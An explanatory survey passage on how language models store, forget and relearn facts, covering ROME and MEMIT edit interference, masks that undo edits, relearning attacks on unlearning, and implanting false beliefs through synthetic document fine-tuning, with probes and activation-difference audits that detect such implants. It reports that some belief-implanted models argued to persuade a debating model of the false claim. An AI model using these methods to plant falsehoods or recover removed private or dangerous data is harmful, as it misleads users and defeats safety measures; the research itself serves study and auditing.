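*Knowledge in Superposition* derives this accumulation from ROME's formula. Applying the formula n times to the same matrix moves the value of another key k by

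p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ,

where

pᵢ = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) and δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the overlap between k and the key of edit i, with the same correction for ordinary keys as in a single ROME edit. δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own value, and it depends on Wᵢ₋₁, the matrix after the previous edits. For a fact inserted by edit j, only the terms from later edits count, so the earliest edits receive the most interference. If all the overlaps were zero, any number of edits would leave other values unchanged.

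The study measured the overlap between the keys of 128 facts in 11 models from the GPT, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer of every model had some overlap. For most pairs of keys it was close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. Within a family, larger models had more of their overlaps close to zero.

In the first layer of GPT-J, for example, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, and an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's. The paper suggests that such pairs overlap because their facts are closely related. But the two names also end the same way, as do "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", another pair with an overlap of 1.00. If the keys come from the last token of each name, as in ROME, the first layer may have little besides that ending to distinguish the names.

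The paper concludes that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, but in the formula, the damage also depends on the size of each edit. The paper also argues that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. Like Guo's budget for edits, this assumes that the disturbances all point the same way.

A steadily growing sum doesn't by itself explain a sudden collapse either. Edits may get larger as they undo earlier damage, as in the table at the start. It's also possible that many answers fail at around the same time, since an answer changes only when a wrong one becomes more probable than the right one.

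### Twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) kept the facts the same and varied how a model learned them. They taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. For example, they taught it that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They fine-tuned the model instead of using ROME or a similar editing method. For each fact, they trained a LoRA addition to the attention and MLP matrices and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

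They compared two kinds of training text:

- *Repeated statements* gave the same sentence over and over, in two fixed formats.
- *Varied examples* gave 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a described situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The test questions did not appear in the training text. Some asked for the fact itself, while others required the model to use it, such as by working out whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid if it held liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. Immediately after learning one fact from repeated statements, models could often recite it but not use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, compared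 with 3 to 4 points higher after learning from varied examples.

The difference was much larger after all 20 facts had been added. Under strict grading, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when every fact came from repeated statements, and 46% when every fact came from varied examples. The figures for a second set of invented facts were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model has the fact in its prompt and the model is trained to match the copy's predictions without the fact in its own prompt. With prompts from the varied examples, the model retained 13% when trained on the copy's answers and 27% or 31% when trained on its own answers. Training directly on the varied examples worked better.

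### The later lessons matter

Varied examples could help because they store a fact more firmly, or because they do less damage to facts that are already there. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the training text for each part independently. They did this for 24 different first facts, with three runs each. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact at the end:

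| Training text for the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the first fact lowered it by 2.4 points, which is within the range of chance. Varied examples therefore protected facts the model had already learned, including those learned from repeated statements.

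This fits the formula for repeated edits, in which the disturbance to an old value depends on the later changes and the old key, but not on how the network acquired that value. French had also noted in 1991 that training a network on an association 1,000 times instead of 100 did not make it forget the association any more slowly.

### Loss of the answer without loss of the statement

After the model forgot a fact, a sentence stating it sometimes remained more probable than before the model learned it. For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues recorded the log-probability of such a sentence before the model learned the fact, just after, and at the end of the series. With repeated statements, the model could no longer answer any question about a fact correctly in 54 cases, counting each run separately. In these cases, a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained.

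Keeping 69% of the gain is less than it sounds, because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose learning a fact raised the natural log-probability of its sentence by 20. If 69% of that gain remains, the sentence is still about a million times more probable than before the model learned the fact, but about 500 times less probable than just afterwards. Some of the remaining gain might come from the model's growing familiarity with sentences of this kind. The result shows that the later training had not fully reversed the effect of the first, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the answer.

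The wrong answers suggest that the facts were competing. Of 327 wrong answers about these forgotten facts, 225 (69%) contained material from a fact the model learned later. For example, the model might answer a question about zorvathine with a fact about something else.

The training also did more general damage. After the model was trained on varied examples of 20 facts, its average score on 100 unrelated tasks had dropped from 81% to 62%. It could still use most new invented facts when they were in the prompt, but its accuracy had fallen from 83% before the series to 74%. These checks cover only the models trained on varied examples. The 54 forgotten facts come from models trained on repeated statements, which may have been damaged more.

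### Overlap between updates and overlap between facts

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether making successive updates use different directions would reduce interference, as might be expected if interference comes from overlap. They used O-LoRA, which penalises each new LoRA addition for responding to the same input directions as earlier ones. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical directions. Strict accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show a benefit.

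The updates had very little overlap to remove. Each one responds to 16 directions, and the vectors in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions, so two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006. The updates already overlapped only slightly more than that.

Separating the updates also doesn't guarantee that a new update will leave an old fact unchanged. Suppose the old update responds to the direction (1, 0) and the new one to (0, 1). These directions are orthogonal, but an old fact with the activity pattern (1, 1) activates both updates, so the new update changes the model's output for that fact. To protect the fact, the new update would have to be orthogonal to the fact's activity pattern, which AlphaEdit attempts for its sample of keys. The experiment is therefore evidence against overlap between updates as the main cause of forgetting, but it doesn't show how much the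 overlap between facts matters.

### Why varied examples do less damage

Both models learned the same facts in the same order, so overlap between the facts can't explain the difference between 1% and 46%. The updates must have differed in size, direction or both.

Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples did, presumably because more varied steps partly cancel each other out. Larger changes cause more interference. O'Neill and colleagues did not match the sizes of the updates, and they acknowledge that the difference in size could account for part of the benefit of varied examples.

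The direction of the weight changes may matter too. All questions put to a chat model share a format, so their activity patterns probably share a large component. Training on repeated statements does nothing to limit the new sentence to questions about its subject, and it can easily make the sentence more probable by attaching it to that shared component. The sentence could then turn up in answers to other questions, as the later facts did. Varied examples require different answers to different questions, so a single response attached to the question format would often be wrong.

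In the earlier ape example, the lessons about gibbons and orangutans similarly shifted the association with liking onions to the feature that only chimpanzees have. Varied examples might do the same for a new fact without mentioning any old ones, which would explain how they protect facts that aren't rehearsed.

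## What remains of the old fact after an edit

If an edited model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its answer doesn't show what has happened to Paris. Suppose that before the edit, three layers each add 2 points to the score for Paris, and nothing adds points for Rome. At least three different changes would make the model answer "Rome":

| Outcome | Paris | Rome | What would bring Paris back |
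|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten: the three layers now give their points to Rome | 0 | 6 | Only teaching the fact again |
| Outweighed: the three layers still favour Paris, but another layer adds 10 points for Rome | 6 | 10 | Removing the 10 points |
| Not reached: the three layers would still favour Paris, but the pattern that triggers them no longer arrives, and another layer adds 6 points for Rome | 0 | 6 | Restoring the pattern |

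One edit can combine all three. ROME overwrites the value that the edited matrix returns for the tower's key, but it leaves the weights of other layers that favour Paris unchanged. The new value may outweigh what some of those layers add. It also changes the running sum that later layers receive, so others may no longer respond as they did before.

### Recovery without rehearsal

Experiments in the 1980s showed that a network can seem to lose memories that its weights still largely hold. Hinton and Sejnowski reported in 1986 that when they retrained a damaged network on some of the items it had learned, it also got better at the items they left out. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) measured and explained this effect.

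Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 associations between random patterns of ten 0s and 1s, and after 1,300 sweeps it had learned them perfectly. They then taught it five new associations in 400 sweeps without rehearsing the old ones, which made its recall of the old ones worse. When they retrained the network on 50 of the old associations, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The result held even when they retrained only 10 and tested the other 90. Because the pairings were random, the network could not have inferred the other associations from the retrained ones, so information about them must still have been in the weights.

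Retraining a damaged network on one association can partly restore another, and geometry explains why. A network with two input units and one linear output unit has only two weights, so each setting of them is a point on a plane. The settings that give the right answer for one association form a line. A second association has its own line, and the network gets both right only where the lines cross. Damage moves the weights away from the crossing in a random direction, and a little retraining on the first association moves them straight towards its line. If the lines cross at 60 degrees, this step also brings the weights closer to the second line for two thirds of the possible directions of damage.

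The benefit depends on how much the two input patterns overlap. On average, a small step of retraining on one association improves the other by cos²θ times as much as a direct step on the other would, where θ is the angle between the patterns. For random patterns of 0s and 1s, cos θ is about 1/2, so the benefit is about 1/4 of that from a direct step. Suppose 50 of 100 associations get one step each, and count the improvement from a direct step as 1. An association left out gains 50 × 1/4 = 12.5, while a rehearsed one gains 1 + 49 × 1/4 = 13.25. The association left out therefore improves 94% as much as a rehearsed one, which agrees well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of networks without hidden units. With 10 rehearsed associations, the figure is 77%. These figures apply to the start of retraining, and the benefit fades as the rehearsed associations approach their right answers.

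Patterns of 0s and 1s overlap this much because they tend to share many 1s. With activities of +1 and −1, random patterns in a large network are nearly orthogonal, and one association hardly helps another. But a larger network can hold more associations, so the small benefits add up. If a network with n input units learns n such associations and rehearses half of them, the ratio is about 1/3 however large n is.

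Hinton and Plaut wanted to recover old memories without losing new ones, so they gave each connection two weights, which add together. The slow weight holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight learns quickly and shrinks by 1% after every update. Briefly retraining the network on a few old associations makes the fast weights cancel the changes that the new associations made to the slow weights, and the old memories return. As the fast weights fade, the new associations come back. The slow weights thus hold enough information to produce either set of associations, depending on the fast weights.

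Rehearsing related facts can undo part of an edit, even though an edit is not random damage. In the earlier example of apes and onions, the smallest change that raised the chimpanzee's output from 0 to 1 set each of its three weights to 1/3. If the network then rehearses only that gorillas, gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, until it gets all three right, the two weights that all apes share fall from 1/3 to 1/21. The chimpanzee's output falls to 3/7, more than halfway back to its old value, although the network rehearsed nothing about chimpanzees. The edit survives mainly in the chimpanzee's own weight, which the other apes don't use.

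### Forgetting that reverses itself

Language models also keep traces of facts they can no longer state, as the experiment with twenty invented facts showed. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new biographies that overlapped with B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new biographies continued, even though no fact from A appeared again. It then slowly declined.

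To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a small associative memory in which every key has one component shared by all keys and one of its own. The answers to A lie in one half of the vocabulary, while the answers to B and to the new facts lie in the other half. Early in training, all the errors on the new facts require the same correction, towards the second half. The network makes this correction through the shared component, which shifts the outputs for all old keys in the same direction. The answers to A now rank below answers from the second half, but because they shift together, most of A's right answers still rank first within their own half.

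Recall of A recovers only if the network has a normalisation step, which holds the size of the internal pattern fixed, so that a larger shared part leaves less room for the parts specific to each fact. At first a larger shared part helps, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the larger shared part interferes, and further training reverses the increase. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the final decline. When Palit and colleagues removed only the portion of the first layer's weight change that acted on the shared part, recall of A returned almost entirely. So during the collapse the new answers had outweighed most of A without overwriting it, and the overwriting came later and more slowly.

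How quickly a model relearns a fact can show whether traces of it remain. Zhou (2026) tested this in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* with copies of the model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy learned an invented fact, another saw the same names and answers without the connection between them, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All then trained on the same stream of other facts. Afterwards, the first copy relearned the fact faster than the second, saving about 18% of the updates that a completely new fact needs. The third copy had no such advantage, so familiarity with the question is an unlikely explanation. However, the first copy had only partly forgotten the fact and still favoured the right answer somewhat more before relearning began. Its advantage survived a statistical adjustment for this, but the experiment doesn't show that a memory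 can remain without affecting the model's output.

### One mask for many edits

These experiments concern forgetting through further training. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether old facts also survive ROME and MEMIT edits meant to replace them. They looked for a fixed set of weights in the edited matrix whose removal would restore the old answer for any edited fact.

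A mask assigns 1 or 0 to every weight in the matrix, keeping the weight or setting it to zero. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained one mask per model on 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact. The training rewarded the mask for making the old answer more probable than the new one, penalised it for removing more than about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original ones. The edited weights themselves stayed frozen. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once and trained the mask on one of the edited layers. They then applied each mask to edits it had not seen:

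| Method and model | Weights removed | Old answer beats new one | Top answer matches original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7% of cases. The ROME masks also reversed edits to ten kinds of relation they were not trained on, with success rates of 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

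A mask trained on other facts can't contain the old city of a landmark that wasn't in its training data, so that information must still be in the model, though not necessarily in the edited matrix. ROME changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and the mask may let the other layers determine the answer. Only 18% of the weights the mask removed were among those ROME had altered most, so it doesn't work by finding the largest changes. Setting the most altered 30% of the weights to zero reversed over 90% of edits, but choosing them requires a copy of the original matrix, while a trained mask needs only the edited one.

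### An oversized signal

Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds by outweighing the old fact. They measured how much each layer's output raised the score of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited contributed 4.55 to the new answer, 35 times the 0.13 it had contributed to the original answer in the unedited model. Later attention layers also contributed far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Later MLP layers contributed in broadly similar patterns to the old and new answers. The masks removed the attention peaks in both models and left most of the MLP activity unchanged.

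ROME's procedure makes an oversized signal likely, because it adjusts the new value until the new answer is highly probable. In GPT-2 XL, edited answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. The signal also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures this error, rose from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 after a ROME edit, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. MEMIT edits did little such damage, and the mask slightly increased perplexity after them.

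The claim that later layers "over-attend" to the edit goes slightly beyond these measurements. An attention layer contributes more to an answer if it gives more weight to the edited position or the same weight to a larger vector. The contributions alone don't show which of these happened, although earlier work that Holmov and colleagues cite did find excessive attention to edited subjects.

They also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits depend on these weights, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them, and the mask also deletes part of whatever ROME writes. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to these weights in particular.

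A second study of edited models reached a similar conclusion about attention but found a larger role for MLP layers. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) split the probability of an answer into contributions from each layer and compared successful edits with failed ones. They used GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, with 120 test edits from each of two datasets. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP layers in the middle of the model together suppressed the old one. Editing may therefore disturb how MLP layers process the old fact more than the mask study suggests.

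The same pattern appeared across ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing. In-context editing only states the new fact in the prompt, so the old fact is certainly still in the weights. Suppression of the old answer therefore doesn't show that an edit has erased the old fact. Cao and colleagues also changed answers without changing the weights, by shifting the outputs of these attention layers while the model ran. On GPT-2 XL, this produced the new answer in 99% of cases and in 93% of rewordings.

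The evidence that edits drown out the old fact comes from two closely related editing methods and three models with at most seven billion parameters each, and Holmov and colleagues traced the mechanism in only two of those models. In Llama 3.2, even the edited answers had an average probability of only about 0.0002, so a "successful" edit may often have made the new answer more probable than the old one but still unlikely to be given. All the edits contradicted facts that the models had learned from a great deal of text, such as the tower's location in Paris, and an edit that updates a little-known fact might have less to drown out. Between 18% and 32% of unseen edits did not reverse, either because the old fact was gone or perhaps only because a mask made for other edits missed it.

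### Unlearning and the test by retraining

Whether the old fact survives matters most in unlearning, which aims to make a trained model lose certain information, for example because it is private or dangerous. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem, in which the target is a new answer for editing and a neutral answer for unlearning. In the paper's tests, edits tended to spread too far among related facts, while unlearning did not spread far enough.

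Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has really lost this date, its weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those it would have had if the year had been 1949. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, the mutual information between the new weights and the answer must be zero:

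I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can compute how much of a fact remains in a language model's weights, so researchers devised a test that closely resembles Hinton and Plaut's experiment. After a model has unlearned a set of unrelated facts, the tester retrains it on four fifths of them and asks about the last fifth. Correct answers above the level of guessing must come from information left in the weights, because the retraining facts give no clue to the others. As a check, the researchers retrained a model on part of a set of random birthdays it had never seen, and it answered only 31% of the questions about the held-out birthdays correctly.

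Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts that models had learned in their original training, whichever unlearning method Deeb and Roger had used. Birthdays they had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove, and retraining recovered under 35% of the accuracy for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are stored more superficially, in which case tests on invented facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

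Newer methods do much better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried several on Llama 3.1 8B. One of their tasks was to unlearn the years of twentieth-century events, on which the original model scored 68.4%:

| Method | After unlearning | Held-out years after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles internal activity on the topic | 33.0% | 64.3% |
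| MLP Breaking, which turns MLP outputs away from their old directions | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| RMU, avoiding dominant directions | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking, avoiding dominant directions | 25.9% | 30.9% |

Dominant directions are those along which the model's internal patterns vary most, and many facts share them. Ordinary unlearning makes most of its changes there, and retraining on any similar facts reverses those changes quickly. Xiao and colleagues derive that after T steps of retraining, the share of a change that has been undone is about

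1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 90% of a change in one direction, it has undone only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The ape example works the same way, since rehearsal reversed the edit on the shared features and left the chimpanzee's own weight alone.

Shared directions do not always correspond to a shared topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a 2026 paper on harmless retraining data, reports that retraining on sentences with the same form as the unlearned material but different names can revive unlearned answers, even when retraining on sentences about the same names in another form does not. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that resistance to relearning depends on both which weights an unlearning method moves and how far it moves them.

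Low recovery after retraining is weaker evidence that a fact is gone than high recovery is that it remains. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some would not reveal the others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that the last stage of a model can suppress an answer while earlier stages still represent it. The best comparison is a model that never had the information. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes such a model, trained only on the data to be kept. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material, the best of its unlearned models stayed close to this reference, though other methods let more of the material return. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives the reference model the same further training as the unlearned one. In its experiments, which used networks that represent tables of facts rather than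 language models, forgotten facts came back even when the new training data contained none of them.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) goes further by training a new network from random weights to imitate the unlearned model. Because the new network copies the unlearned model's behaviour but none of its weights, it has no obvious way to learn a fact that the unlearned model never reveals.

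### What "the fact was changed" can mean

If an edit has overwritten a fact in the weights, no test should recover the old answer unless the test itself supplies it. No result shows that ROME or MEMIT edits meet this standard, and the masks show that most of the edits they were tried on do not. Meeting it would be hard for a famous fact in any case, because a model that no longer links the Eiffel Tower directly to Paris may still link it to the Paris World's Fair of 1889 and work out the city from there.

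A fact may count as "changed" only because the new answer outweighs the old one, in which case the old answer can return when something weakens the new signal. This fits most of the ROME and MEMIT edits in the mask study. A fact may also count as "changed" because the model no longer reaches the old version, even though it is intact. Later training can then restore access to it, even if the training data never mentions the fact. Either kind of change may be good enough for correcting an outdated answer, as long as the new one holds in use, but not for deleting a private address from a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

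## How to check what an edited model has stored

An editor who has edited a new fact into a model needs to know whether the model stores it the way it stores ordinary knowledge. The editor knows which fact changed and usually still has the original model. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not have the original or know whether anyone edited it, let alone which fact changed, so they can run fewer checks.

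### Belief depth

The usual scores mostly test whether a model repeats its new answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a more demanding standard, which they call belief depth. It has three parts:

- *Generality*: the model uses the fact in tasks where it matters, even if nobody mentions it.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the fact when it re-examines its answer or when someone argues against it.
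- *Internal representation*: the activity patterns for the new claim resemble those for true statements.

They compared three ways to implant a false claim in the language model Llama 3.3 70B:

- *Prompting*: another model wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, each arguing for the claim. The researchers used the most convincing one.
- *AlphaEdit*: they split a description of the claim into single-sentence statements and edited each of them into the weights.
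- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF): they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that all take the claim to be true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To produce the documents for SDF, a language model first lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Training on the documents uses LoRA.

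Each claim comes with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. These paragraphs answer some of the questions that editing the claim alone would leave open, such as whether a year would be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
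| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

### Use and resistance

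One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model applied this claim to related tasks, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

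Models that were given the claims in a prompt, or trained on them through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), used most of the claims in such tasks, though they used the egregious ones less often. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout and often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others.

Models given a false claim through SDF held onto it better under pressure than models given it in a prompt. The researchers told each model that recent training had taught it something false and that it should answer from first principles. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the SDF model's belief fell only slightly. SDF claims also mostly survived a four-turn debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. Some SDF models tried to persuade the second model that the claim was true, citing details from the invented documents.

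High scores for the most recent events are weaker evidence of how well the methods work, because the unedited model often favoured the false version too. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a false version in which nothing happened seemed more likely.

Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with six implanted claims, reason for up to 1,200 tokens barely changed how often its answers matched those claims. It switched between the implanted claim and the original one partway through at most 10% of the time. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F, so the model could still produce the old temperature.

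### Why one altered sentence is not enough

AlphaEdit receives the cake claim as a single replacement of "350F" with "450F" after a phrase about the best temperature for baking cakes. The edit makes "450F" more probable for that phrase and for inputs with similar keys. A question about maintaining bakery equipment has a different key, and its answer should mention worn heating elements, not the number 450. The edit doesn't train the model to infer that answer from the new temperature. For the same reason, an edited model output that Leonardo DiCaprio speaks "Syria".

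The documents supply that practice. One might be a textbook passage on crusts and another a report on oven repairs, and each requires the model to predict different words from the same claim. To test whether this variety matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required using the claim. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of repeated statements with varied examples.

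AlphaEdit also had far less text to learn from, but giving it more rewordings of each statement did not consistently improve its results. Part of the problem is the format it requires. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Adding that it concerned abortion in Kansas in 2022 makes the statement clear, but the activity at the subject's last token then reflects the added words as well as the subject, and the edit attaches the new answer to that mixture. AlphaEdit's poor results here therefore partly reflect a task with many connected statements, which it was not designed to handle.

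A low-rank weight change can implant a deep belief. A LoRA addition of rank one, the lowest possible, also implanted claims well after ten passes through the documents, although a single pass was not enough. ROME's change has rank one too, but different text determines it. The methods also differ in that LoRA can spread its additions over many matrices, while ROME changes one.

Models also learned a claim better when the documents stated it clearly and did not contradict the description. How realistic the documents were mattered much less, and replacing the people and institutions in them with famous or unknown ones made almost no difference.

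### A law of gravity that contradicts too much

The force of gravity between two bodies falls with the square of their distance. After SDF on the false claim that it falls with the cube, the model used the cube in physics problems, and the claim even affected its estimates of how easily astronomers find planets around other stars. But the model could pick out the error when it was given a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong.

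The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts many other facts. Under an inverse square law, the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun grows with its distance to the power 3/2. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts about 12 Earth years (5.2^1.5). Under an inverse cube law, the time grows with the square of the distance, and Jupiter's year would last 27 Earth years. A circular orbit would also be unstable, so the slightest disturbance would send a planet spiralling inwards or outwards. The model has learned about the length of Jupiter's year, the tides and the paths of spacecraft from a great deal of text, and training on 40,000 documents about gravity leaves most of that knowledge in place. The baking temperature of cakes has fewer consequences, and fewer of them appear in the training data.

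Across the 24 claims, the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted how well SDF worked, with r² near 0.6 for most tests. SDF also needed more varied documents for egregious claims. For one of them, training for the same amount on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones lowered the rate of belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues used linear probes to compare internal patterns. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to label a statement true or false. They trained probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. Except for egregious claims, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false after prompting or SDF. Prompted models pass this test but still abandon the claim under pressure, so a probe result alone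 is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

In a harder test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activity patterns that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probes caught most implanted falsehoods but missed all the SDF claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

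A probe can separate the two groups for reasons other than truth. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and one probe partly relied on whether a statement seemed normal. The implanted true claims were meant to guard against such shortcuts but may not have removed them all.

### Getting the same effect from a prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and trained Qwen3-8B to follow each claim with a document that assumed it was true. They tested the model on claims that were not in its training data.

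In one test, the prompt stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asked how high Canada's capital is above sea level. A response counted as belief only if it was consistent with the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the model met this standard 9% of the time originally, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and results were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

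On indirect questions and estimates, the model did nearly as well as SDF for most grades of claim, but it abandoned claims more easily when the user challenged them. It did worst on events that happened after its training data ended, which are the easiest claims for SDF. The model had no knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for fitting the claim without mentioning the prompt. Its belief rate rose, but this reward is nearly the same as the measure of success, so the model may only have learned to stop naming its source. They also translated its internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the trained model, a false claim in the marked part of the prompt produced no more of these terms than a true one, whereas in the original model it produced many. This suggests that the trained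 model does not represent the claim as false, at least in a way these words would reveal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a related problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*: a prompt may change what a model believes or only lead it to play a role. Sutradhar and Roger therefore don't claim that the model believes statements about its own situation, for which they measured only behaviour.

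### Traces on unrelated text

Deep implantation also has side effects. After SDF on a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model brought up the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. Sutradhar and Roger also found that ordinary SDF made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary river, and that their own method mostly avoided this.

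An auditor can use such leakage by asking a model whether it has any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that this question often revealed the implanted claim, probably because the documents used so many words expressing surprise. Generating the documents in more neutral language might remove this clue.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces that do not depend on what the model says. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activity at a middle layer for the first five tokens. Averaging the difference over all texts gives one vector for each position:

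δ = average of (activity after − activity before).

δ revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though none of the texts were related to it. The researchers read δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model in the middle of a prompt that invites repetition, so that the predicted next word showed what δ encodes. For a model fine-tuned on the false cake claims, the most likely next words included "culinary". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activity while it answered ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model began to write about baking methods.

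They gave these readings to a second language model, an auditor that could ask the models five questions. Across 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims through SDF, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An auditor without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Both auditors found details harder to identify. The one with the readings scored at least four points out of five in 30% of cases, and the one without them in 1%. For the cake model, the auditor with the readings might report training on technical baking instructions but miss the temperature.

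The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its error by making baking-related text more likely in every context. When the researchers replaced the activity along δ with that of the original model, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

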